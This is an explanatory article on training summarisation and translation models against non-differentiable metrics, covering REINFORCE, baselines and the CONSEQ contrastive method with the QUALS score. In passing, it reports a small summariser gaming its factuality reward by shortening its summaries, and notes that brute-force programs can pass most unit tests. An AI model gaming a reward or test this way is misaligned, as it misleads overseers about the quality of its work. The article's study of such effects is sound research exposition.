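# Training text generators on non-differentiable metrics with sets of good and bad outputs

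## Why a factuality score cannot be trained on directly

Most programs that summarise, translate or answer questions are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. Developers train such a network on human-written examples by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make those examples more probable. The gradient, the list of derivatives of a loss with respect to each parameter, gives the direction in which to adjust them. A computer can score, with varying reliability, some of the qualities people most want in generated text, such as whether a summary agrees with its source article or whether a piece of code passes its tests. But these scores provide no gradient, so they cannot be used as the loss in ordinary training.

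Because of how these networks produce text, they cannot be trained directly on a factuality score, but the score can be used to choose training examples. *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering* (Nan, Nogueira dos Santos et al., 2021) proposes an algorithm called CONSEQ that scores human-written summaries and the model's own, sorts them into a good set and a bad set, and trains the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely.

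### The probability of a whole text

A sequence model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given an input $x$, say a news article, and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary as the next token. The probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

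Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. Every possible output, even a terrible one, gets some probability, and these probabilities sum to one.

Likelihood training takes an input together with its reference $y^*$, the human-written target, and minimises

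$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Each term in the loss is a smooth function of the parameters, so the gradient is easy to compute. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed to two weaknesses of this training method. During training the model only continues human-written text, but in use it must continue its own text, including its mistakes. The loss is also computed word by word, while people judge the output as a whole.

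The second weakness matters a good deal for facts. Suppose the reference is "The Ebola vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019". At the fifth word, the loss depends only on the probability of "approved", so moving some of that probability to "licensed" raises the loss exactly as much as moving it to "rejected". Nan and colleagues give a real example. In a news article, the former boxing champion Lennox Lewis said that Wladimir Klitschko had "a chink in his armour" and that Anthony Joshua was going after him. BART-large, a pretrained model that they had fine-tuned by likelihood training, produced a fluent summary in which Joshua had the chink in his armour.

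### What the metrics compute

ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures word overlap with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with gaps. Researchers mostly report an F1 score, which balances the share of the output's words that occur in the reference against the share of the reference's words that occur in the output. BLEU is a similar score from machine translation.

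A summary can score high on this kind of overlap and still get the fact wrong. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu et al., 2022), a survey of such errors, lists the summary "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019" for a source passage that reports the approval. Nine of its ten words and seven of its nine word pairs match the reference above, which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.90 and a ROUGE-2 of 0.78. A true summary in different words, "US regulators cleared an Ebola vaccine in 2019", gets 0.44 and 0.25.

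That pair is made up, but real systems produce similar cases. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) includes several machine summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative politician who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The party, the first name and the election result are all wrong, but the summary still scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, compared with the same system's average of 30.0 over the 500 articles in the study. Human annotators also marked which summaries were faithful to their articles, and the rank correlation between their judgements and ROUGE-1 was only 0.197.

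A question-answering check tests the facts more directly. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes a version in which one model generates questions from the summary and a second answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average agreement between the two answers. For the false Ebola summary, a question might be "Who rejected the Ebola vaccine?" The answer from the summary is "the FDA", but the model should find no answer in the source, which contains no rejection. On one set of news summaries, this score correlated with human judgement much better than ROUGE-2 did (0.55 against 0.18). But a similar check that Maynez and colleagues ran on BBC summaries had almost no correlation with human judgement (0.044), in part because the answering model could find the expected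 answer in the article even when the question was based on an invented detail.

For code, the metric is a set of unit tests, which run the program on given inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call training on such feedback a standard recipe and describe two scores: 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, or the fraction of tests passed. The fraction gives partial credit to a program that passes nine tests out of ten, but using it instead of the all-or-nothing score changed the share of problems solved at the first attempt by only −2.2 to +0.3 percentage points across four pairings of model and training algorithm. The fraction can mislead, because a brute-force hack can pass most of the tests and a nearly correct program can fail most of them.

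### Factual consistency and factuality

"Factually correct" can mean two things, and the scores above do not all measure the same one. Factual consistency, which many papers call "faithfulness", is agreement with the source document, while factuality is truth about the world. Nan and colleagues call a summary consistent if it contains only statements a reader could infer from the source.

An answer can be factual without being consistent with its source document, and vice versa. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and a user who asks where, according to the document, the games took place. The answer "Paris" would be true but inconsistent with the document, while "Mars" would be consistent but false. The paper also notes that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which people may dispute, whereas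 judging consistency requires only the document.

Studies differ on how often unsupported statements are true. Maynez and colleagues had annotators look up the unsupported content in machine summaries and found that over 90% of the summaries with material from outside the article were wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much unsupported content was true. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as factual only if all of its information was correct, while Cao and colleagues judged names and other entities one at a time.

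The references also pose a problem for likelihood training. In the BBC dataset, the "summary" is the journalist's opening sentence, and journalists add details they know, such as a first name or a year. Annotators found unsupported words in 76.9% of these references, about as often as in the machine summaries. The additions were presumably true, but a model that learns to imitate them learns to add details that are not in the article, and it lacks the reporter's knowledge needed to get them right. Raising the probability of the reference is therefore not the right goal if one wants consistency.

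### Where the gradient disappears

Suppose the model is certain of every word in the Ebola sentence except the fifth, where it gives "approved" a probability of 0.60 and "rejected" 0.40. It draws a word at random according to these probabilities and gets "rejected", so a consistency check gives the finished sentence a 0. If a small change to the parameters then raises the probability of "approved" to 0.61, the sentence already drawn still scores 0. The change only lowers the probability of drawing that sentence, from 0.40 to 0.39.

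The reward $r(y, x)$ is the number that the metric gives to output $y$. It does not contain the parameters $\theta$, so for any fixed output its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero. Always picking the most probable word would remove the randomness, but the reward would then jump from 0 to 1 when the probability of "approved" rises above one half. The slope is zero on either side of the jump and undefined at the jump itself. The literature calls such a metric non-differentiable. The term is slightly loose, because the problem lies less in the metric's own formula than in the discrete choice of tokens between the parameters and the metric.

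Using a neural scorer does not solve this problem by itself. BARTScore, for example, is computed by a pretrained network that is differentiable throughout. But Girard and Piccardi (2026), who wanted to train a story-rewriting model on BARTScore, explain in *DTO* that it takes discrete tokens as input, so derivatives can flow back through the scoring network only as far as those tokens. A question-answering score has two such breaks because, as Nan and colleagues note, derivatives would have to pass back through the generated questions and answers as well as the summary.

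Girard and Piccardi's workaround is to skip the choice of a token. A network represents each token as a vector, its embedding. If $p_t$ holds the generator's probabilities at position $t$ and $E$ is the scorer's table of embeddings, they feed the scorer the average

$$e_t = p_t^{\top} E$$

which for the fifth word above would be 60% of the vector for "approved" plus 40% of the vector for "rejected" (they also add some random noise to the probabilities, to explore more outputs). This "soft token" varies smoothly with the parameters, and their model did better than one with likelihood training alone. But the scorer is now grading a blend that corresponds to no sentence anyone could read, and the method needs a scorer that accepts such blends. ROUGE counts actual words. A compiler cannot run the average of two programs.

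### The expected reward

The way out for an arbitrary metric is to stop asking about the score of one output and ask about the average score of everything the model might write:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(y, x) \right] = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y, x)$$

This is the expected reward for one input, and training averages it over all inputs. In the Ebola example, with a reward of 1 for the true sentence and 0 for the false one, $J$ is the probability of "approved", which is 0.60. The nudge that left the drawn sentence's score unchanged raises $J$ to 0.61.

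In general $J$ is a sum in which each term is a fixed number times a smooth function of the parameters. Its gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{y} r(y, x)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

and the reward enters only as a coefficient. Nobody needs its derivative; it is enough to be able to compute it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, used this fact to train translation systems on BLEU, and illustrate the objective with a toy case in which only three translations are possible. They work with losses to minimise; with the signs flipped, their numbers are these:

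| Translation | Reward | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected reward $J$ | | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The rewards are the same in every column. Only the probabilities change, and $J$ rises as they shift towards A. A good part of the gain between Models 1 and 2 comes from moving probability from B, the worst translation, to C, which is mediocre but better. This differs from likelihood training, which does not favour C over B when A is the reference.

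Computing $J$ exactly is infeasible because there are too many possible outputs. Ranzato and colleagues say a typical vocabulary has at least 10,000 words and a typical sentence has 10 to 30. For a sentence of 20 words, the sum therefore has at least $10^{80}$ terms, and each would need its own run of the metric.

One approach is to estimate the gradient of $J$ from a few outputs sampled from the model. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, does this, and its estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Shen and colleagues instead replaced the full sum with a sum over about 100 sampled translations. The second approach doesn't use the gradient of $J$ and uses the reward only to sort outputs. It scores a pool of references and model samples, puts high scorers in one set and low scorers in another, and trains on both sets with a loss built from their probabilities, which are differentiable.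 CONSEQ uses the second approach, which its inventors chose after trying the first.

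## REINFORCE: an unbiased gradient with high variance

REINFORCE, the sampling method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of the expected reward $J$ correctly on average but with a lot of noise. When Nan and colleagues trained their summarisation model with REINFORCE, it soon stopped producing readable text. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about how much the algorithm itself causes such failures.

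### From a sum over all outputs to one sample

The gradient of $J$ is the sum of $r(y,x)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all possible outputs. Sampling a few of them does not help while the sum has this form, because the factors $\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$ are not probabilities. Some are negative, and together they add up to zero. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gets around this:

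$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Putting the right-hand side into the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y,x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(y,x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

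Each term now carries the output's own probability as its weight, so the sum is an average over what the model writes, and a sample can estimate an average. REINFORCE draws one output $\hat{y}$ and computes

$$\hat{g} = r(\hat{y},x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

It then moves the parameters a small step in that direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \hat{g}$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The estimate $\hat{g}$ is unbiased, meaning that its average over everything the model might have sampled is exactly $\nabla_\theta J$.

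Likelihood training also uses the factor $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$, but with the reference in place of the sample $\hat{y}$. REINFORCE in effect treats the model's own sample as a reference and multiplies the gradient by the reward. A sample with reward 0 has no effect on the update, and a sample with a negative reward becomes less likely.

### An example with three outputs

Suppose an input has three possible outputs. A has probability 0.2 and reward 1, B has probability 0.7 and reward 0, and C, the human reference, has probability 0.1 and reward 1. The expected reward is $J = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$.

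Let the model have one parameter per output, a logit $z_i$, which is a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. When the model samples output $j$, the derivative of $\log p_j$ with respect to $z_i$ is $1 - p_i$ if $i = j$ and $-p_i$ otherwise. Averaging over the three outputs gives the exact gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

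This comes to $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$ for A, $0.7 \times (-0.3) = -0.21$ for B and $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$ for C. Both good outputs should gain and B should lose, and A should gain twice as fast as C because it is twice as probable.

REINFORCE sees only one of the three outputs at a time:

| Sampled output | Chance | Estimate for A's logit | Estimate for B's logit | Estimate for C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
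| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | | 0.14 | −0.21 | 0.07 |

The averages match the true gradient exactly, but no single row is close to them. Seven draws in ten produce B and leave the model unchanged. When the model draws C, the update lowers A's logit, even though A is just as good.

The variance of the estimate for A's logit is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

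$$0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.7 \times 0^2 + 0.1 \times (-0.2)^2 - 0.14^2 = 0.132 - 0.0196 \approx 0.112$$

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.34, more than twice the quantity that REINFORCE estimates. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the true value would require averaging about 570 samples.

### Subtracting a baseline

Williams also proposed a remedy, which is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from the reward:

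$$\hat{g}_b = \left( r(\hat{y},x) - b \right) \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

The baseline may depend on the input and on the current parameters, but not on the sample $\hat{y}$. The average of the subtracted term is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) \right] = b \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

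The probabilities sum to one for any parameters, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline therefore affects the variance of the gradient estimate but not its mean.

In the example, take $b = 0.3$, the average reward. The estimate for A's logit becomes $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ when the model samples A, $-0.3 \times (-0.2) = 0.06$ when it samples B, and $0.7 \times (-0.2) = -0.14$ when it samples C. The mean is still $0.112 + 0.042 - 0.014 = 0.14$, and the variance is

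$$0.2 \times 0.56^2 + 0.7 \times 0.06^2 + 0.1 \times (-0.14)^2 - 0.14^2 = 0.0672 - 0.0196 \approx 0.048$$

This is less than half the earlier figure. Most of the gain comes from A, because the estimate from drawing A falls from 0.8 to 0.56, closer to the true 0.14. B's reward is below average, so the common draw now also carries some information. The average reward is a convenient baseline but not the best one. For A's logit, $b = 0.825$ would reduce the variance to 0.0035. A badly chosen baseline can increase the variance. With $b = 2$ it would be 0.224, twice as high as with no baseline.

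The simplest baseline is a running average of past rewards. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) also uses a leave-one-out baseline: the model writes $k$ outputs for the same input, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the other $k-1$. If four samples earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first has a baseline of 1/3 and a weight of 2/3, while the second has a baseline of 2/3 and a weight of −2/3. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) lists other baselines now in use, including the mean reward of the whole group of samples, the mean of the training batch, and the prediction of a critic, which is a second network trained to predict rewards. A group mean includes the sample's own reward and so breaks the independence condition, but subtracting it only scales the expected gradient by $(k-1)/k$, without changing its direction.

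### Why long outputs make matters worse

Real outputs are much less probable than A or C. Suppose C had a probability of 0.001, with the difference going to B. The exact gradient for C's logit would fall from 0.07 to about 0.0008, and the model would sample C about once in a thousand draws. No baseline would fix the small gradient, because baselines don't change the exact gradient. As a result, a model takes a long time to raise the probability of a good output that is currently unlikely, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*.

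Good outputs are rarer when the text is longer. If a summary requires 20 choices and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, about 12% of its samples are entirely right. With 100 such choices, about one in 38,000 is. Almost all samples then get the same low reward, and a sample whose reward equals its baseline contributes nothing to the gradient.

The second difficulty is that a single reward covers the whole text. Since $\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$ is a sum over tokens, the estimate is

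$$\hat{g}_b = \left( r(\hat{y},x) - b \right) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

and every token gets the same weight. If the model writes that the FDA "rejected" the Ebola vaccine and the summary scores below the baseline, the update pushes down "vaccine" and "2019" along with "rejected". Over many samples the pushes on the innocent words cancel, because those words occur in good summaries too. In any one sample they are noise, and when a single word decides the reward, the noise grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text while the useful signal stays the same size. Reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from rewards, calls this the credit assignment problem, and *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of training methods for large language models, still counts it among the main limitations of training on one reward per output.

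Failures can also contribute more to the updates than successes. In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that when they trained language models to reason, tokens from better-than-average answers were a minority, both in number and in their contribution to the loss. They attribute this to the models failing often early in training and writing longer answers to the hard questions that they got wrong.

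### The failed run with BART-large

Nan and colleagues started REINFORCE from a BART-large summariser that they had already fine-tuned by likelihood training, but after a few hundred updates its sampled summaries were unintelligible. The reward came from QUALS, their question-answering score of factual consistency, which needs questions and answers generated from the summary. The question-writing model could not produce meaningful ones from gibberish, so training no longer had a signal that could help the summariser recover.

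The paper reports this in a single sentence. It gives neither the learning rate nor the batch size for the run, and it shows no training curves. For CONSEQ, it gives a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate for likelihood training. The update formula includes a baseline, the reward of a second sequence, but the paper does not explain how that sequence was chosen. The choice matters because, if the baseline sequence usually outscored the samples, most updates would have lowered the probability of the sampled summary without raising that of any particular alternative.

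Nor does the paper mention a KL penalty, a common safeguard that charges the model for drifting away from its starting point. In the version that Ahmadian and colleagues use, the reward becomes

$$R(y,x) = r(y,x) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial, because models trained without it become less coherent. If Nan and colleagues left it out, incoherent text is roughly what one would expect.

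Their run therefore shows that REINFORCE can quickly ruin a competent summariser, but not whether the algorithm or the settings were to blame. A later experiment suggests that the settings matter a good deal. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained summarisers on BBC articles from XSum, one of the two datasets in the CONSEQ paper. Their reward was a classifier's estimate of whether the article implies the summary. They used a variant of REINFORCE with two added safeguards, a KL penalty and a learned critic. Their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, stayed fluent, and human judges found 56.6% of its summaries fully supported by the article, up from 27.3% before this training.

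Model size also mattered. With the same settings, the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept their summaries at about the usual length, while the 220-million-parameter model learned to increase its reward by writing summaries half as long as the references. BART-large, with roughly 400 million parameters, falls between the two smaller models in size, but it belongs to a different model family and failed in a different way, so size is at most part of the explanation.

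### The dispute over translation, 2018 to 2021

The argument about using REINFORCE for text began in machine translation, with models much smaller than today's. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, called such training unstable, especially with deep models and large datasets, but used it to set a record on a standard Chinese–English test. A survey a year later, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), was less favorable, reporting that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on the stronger systems of the day and that in one prominent case human judges had not confirmed the gain in BLEU.

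Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, then asked whether the reward caused the gains at all. They accepted that REINFORCE is unbiased but argued that it converges too slowly to be useful, because a trained translation model concentrates its probability on a few tokens and hardly ever samples the others.

They tested this in a simulation with a single choice among 30,715 tokens, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the right token, 1 for the ten tokens the model initially ranked highest, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 updates, REINFORCE made the right token the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability barely changed even after a million updates. In the real system, when the right token was not already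 first, it was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

One experiment by Choshen and colleagues replaced the reward with a constant. Training on BLEU raised a German–English system's score from 30.31 to 30.73, while giving every sample a reward of 1 raised it to 30.72. By the baseline proof above, a constant reward has an expected gradient of zero, so the model had nothing to learn from it. Choshen and colleagues suspected that the gain came from a "peakiness effect", in which tokens that are already probable become more so. The three-output example shows how this can start. With a constant reward of 1 and no baseline, B's logit would rise by 0.3 in 70% of single updates and fall by 0.7 in the other 30%. The average change is zero, but most updates favour the output that was already most probable.

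Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) answered with a wider set of experiments in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They distinguished further training on the kind of text the system had already been trained on from adaptation to a new kind. To test adaptation, they took a system trained on one collection of German–English text (WMT15) and rewarded it for its translations of another (IWSLT14).

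| Training | BLEU, familiar text | BLEU, new kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward, average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |

The reward made little difference on familiar text, much as Choshen and colleagues had found, but it made a large difference on the new kind of text, where the baseline nearly doubled the gain. The best REINFORCE variant gained 4.5 BLEU points, half of what the system gained from ordinary fine-tuning on the references, which REINFORCE used only to compute its rewards. Peakiness did not explain these results. Rescaling the rewards so that some were negative raised BLEU by almost a point on the new text, yet left the distribution slightly less peaked than plain REINFORCE did.

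The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Choshen and colleagues took their reinforcement learning data from the same collection they had used to pretrain the system, so it probably had little left to learn from a reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that a translation system can learn from a reward when there is more to learn, but they concede that all of these methods would fail if training began from a random model, because it would never sample a translation worth rewarding.

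### Large pretrained models

Ahmadian and colleagues moved the question to language models with about 7 billion parameters. The reward came from a network trained on people's preferences between answers. The usual algorithm for this work was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adds a critic and limits how far each update can go. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with reference answers, and these are the percentages of comparisons that the models won:

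| Method | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out baseline, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

They also tested the tradeoff between bias and variance directly, using a PPO setting that lowers the variance of the gradient estimate but adds some bias. The more they lowered the variance this way, the lower the reward their models reached, and the unbiased setting, which had the highest variance, did best. This suggests that training a text generator on a reward doesn't require giving up an unbiased gradient, at least for models of this kind.

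Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a large pretrained model puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, which keeps the variance low in practice. They attribute the earlier failures to random or weak starting points. That does not fit the BART-large run very well, since that model was pretrained and could already write good summaries. Their explanation also relies on the same concentration of probability that Choshen and colleagues blamed for slow learning. Both accounts can be right, because a concentrated model gives steadier gradients but only explores outputs close to what it already writes, which is a smaller handicap when those outputs usually include a good answer. Ahmadian and colleagues did not try rewards such as ROUGE or BLEU, so their results do not settle how well REINFORCE would work with a metric like QUALS.

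Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly supported REINFORCE, provided it has a baseline. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. REINFORCE with the raw reward lowered the largest model's average accuracy on five English mathematics tests from 32.8% to 30.9%. That model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the reward was measured against the mean of eight samples and divided by their standard deviation, REINFORCE raised accuracy from the same starting point to 38.3%, slightly above the 37.3% of GRPO, a more elaborate algorithm that is now standard for reasoning. REINFORCE also did better with these group-relative rewards than with raw rewards on the other two models.

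*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared REINFORCE, GRPO and PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that searches Wikipedia before it answers. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 43.7% with REINFORCE, 43.3% with GRPO and 42.2% with PPO. These differences are small, but the model trained with REINFORCE needed the fewest searches, and GRPO was the least stable in training.

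*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (November 2026) still describes high variance as a well-known limitation of REINFORCE, and much of the current work on baselines aims to reduce it. The gradient is also guaranteed to be unbiased only when the samples come from the current model. Xi and colleagues found that training stayed stable on fresh samples but became erratic, and could collapse, as the samples grew older.

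## Building the sets of good and bad outputs

CONSEQ uses the reward only to sort outputs into a positive set and a negative set, so what the model learns depends on which outputs are in each set. In the CONSEQ experiments, people wrote every positive output and the model wrote every negative one, so the model could learn to sound more like a journalist as well as to get its facts right.

### The CONSEQ procedure

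The algorithm has five steps:

1. Train the model on the references by likelihood training.
2. Sample new outputs from this model for the training inputs.
3. Score the references and the samples with the metric.
4. Build the positive and negative sets from the scores.
5. Starting from the model of step 1, minimise a contrastive loss that makes the positive set more probable and the negative set less probable.

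Steps 2 to 5 can then start again with the updated model.

For step 4, Nan and colleagues scored every reference with QUALS and took the top $p$% as provisional positives. They did not use all the references because some, especially in XSum, contain details that are missing from the article. For the negatives, they sampled six summaries of each document from the model by top-k sampling, which draws each token from only the $k$ most probable ones (here 50). They kept the lowest-scoring summary of each document and took the bottom $p$% of these across all documents as provisional negatives. They then kept only the documents that appeared in both groups, so each had one good summary and one bad one.

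Here is how this works on five documents with $p = 60$ and invented scores, where higher is better:

| Document | Reference's score | Worst sample's score | Reference in top 60%? | Sample in bottom 60%? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | −1.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | −0.3 | −0.6 | yes | no | no |
| C | −1.4 | −2.2 | no | yes | no |
| D | −0.5 | −1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| E | −1.1 | −0.9 | no | no | no |

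Document B drops out because even the model's worst summary of it is fairly good, and C drops out because its reference is unreliable.

The real datasets shrank much more. On XSum, $p = 30$ worked best on the validation data, and only 6,492 of 203,540 training examples survived (3.2%). On CNN/DailyMail, whose references are about four sentences long and stay close to the article's wording, $p = 50$ worked best, and 48,809 of 287,112 examples survived (17.0%). If the two rankings were unrelated, about 9% and 25% would have survived. Fewer did because documents with high-scoring references tended to have higher-scoring samples too. One possible reason is that QUALS gives higher scores to any summary of certain articles, whatever its quality.

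Nan and colleagues also trained on the provisional sets without discarding the unmatched documents, and the summaries were worse overall. Matching by document keeps the positives and negatives from also differing in topic. Results improved further when the two summaries of a document were in the same minibatch, the small group of examples used for each update.

A single round of steps 2 to 5 gave the best results. All the negatives therefore came from the likelihood-trained model, and they included none of the mistakes the model developed during later training. The paper does not explain why further rounds didn't help.

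An online variant builds the two sets from one small batch of documents at a time. It samples and scores summaries for the batch, selects the sets and updates the model once before taking the next batch. Nan and colleagues ran it on 40 GPUs, each of which handled about six examples at a time and selected two of them for the sets. The samples always come from the current model, but the best and worst of six examples are less extreme than those of a whole dataset. This variant improved factual consistency less than the offline one did.

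### Scoring summaries with QUALS

Sorting requires a score for every reference and every sample, which ruled out QAGS, the question-answering check of Wang and colleagues, because it is too slow. QAGS uses one model to pick out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers, a second to write the questions, and a third to answer them. Nan and colleagues estimated that QAGS would need 93.6 hours on one GPU to score summaries of the 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test articles. At that rate, scoring six samples for each training article would take 14,033 hours, or 584 days.

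QUALS takes 1.7 hours on the same test set. It uses only one model, QAGen, which generates a question followed by its answer from a text. Given a summary, QAGen produces 60 question-answer pairs by diverse beam search, a method that looks for several high-probability outputs and penalises them for resembling one another. QUALS discards pairs whose answer does not occur in the summary and keeps only the most probable pair for each answer. It then uses QAGen to compute how probable the remaining pairs are given the source document instead of the summary.

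For a question $q$ and answer $a$ with $N_q$ and $N_a$ tokens, the average log probability per token given a text $c$ is

$$LL_c(q,a) = \frac{1}{N_q + N_a} \log p_{\text{QAGen}}(q, a \mid c)$$

and the score of a summary $s$ of document $x$ is the average difference over the $M$ remaining pairs:

$$\text{QUALS}(x, s) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left[ LL_x(q_i, a_i) - LL_s(q_i, a_i) \right]$$

A strongly negative score means that the questions and answers fit the summary much better than they fit the document.

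Nan and colleagues illustrate this with a summary about the crash of "AirAsia flight 4U 9525". The article described an AirAsia crash but gave no flight number. The number belonged to the Germanwings flight that crashed in the French Alps, and it appeared in several of the model's training articles. QAGen generated a question about the flight's name, with the answer "4U 9525". This pair scored −2.615, so its tokens were on average about 14 times less probable given the article than given the summary. Another question was about which airline's flight had crashed, with the answer "AirAsia". This pair scored −0.054, a drop in probability of only about 5% per token.

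Subtracting $LL_s$ corrects for bad questions. For example, QAGen generated the question "When did Lee Clark confirm the appointment of Rob Wilson?" and the answer "two-year contract" from a summary about a football club's new manager. This pair is presumably improbable given any text, so a low probability given the article would not mean that the summary is wrong. The subtraction also cancels some of the variation between articles in style, vocabulary and topic.

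QUALS gains its speed by giving up some accuracy. Nan and colleagues grouped summaries by QUALS score and found that the average QAGS score rose steadily from group to group, which they considered sufficient because CONSEQ uses only the ranking. But QAGS scores varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 0.19 on XSum and 0.13 on CNN/DailyMail, on a scale from 0 to 1. QAGS itself correlates only weakly with human judgement on XSum, at 0.17 according to Wang and colleagues. Some of the "worst" samples were therefore probably acceptable summaries that QUALS had underrated, and picking the lowest of six scores makes such mistakes more common.

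### Human positives and machine negatives

The general algorithm lets any candidate into either set, but the experiments did not. The positive set contained references and the negative set contained generated summaries, according to *How to produce factually accurate automatic text summaries*, an Amazon Science article about the method for general readers. The sets therefore differ in more than their facts. Summaries written by BBC journalists and those sampled from a neural network's 50 most probable tokens probably also differ in word choice, sentence length and how often they contain something odd. The loss falls if the model learns any of these differences.

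The sampling method adds another mismatch. For the final evaluation, the models generated summaries with beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial outputs at each step. Random sampling picks improbable words more often, so the negative set may include errors that the finished system would rarely make.

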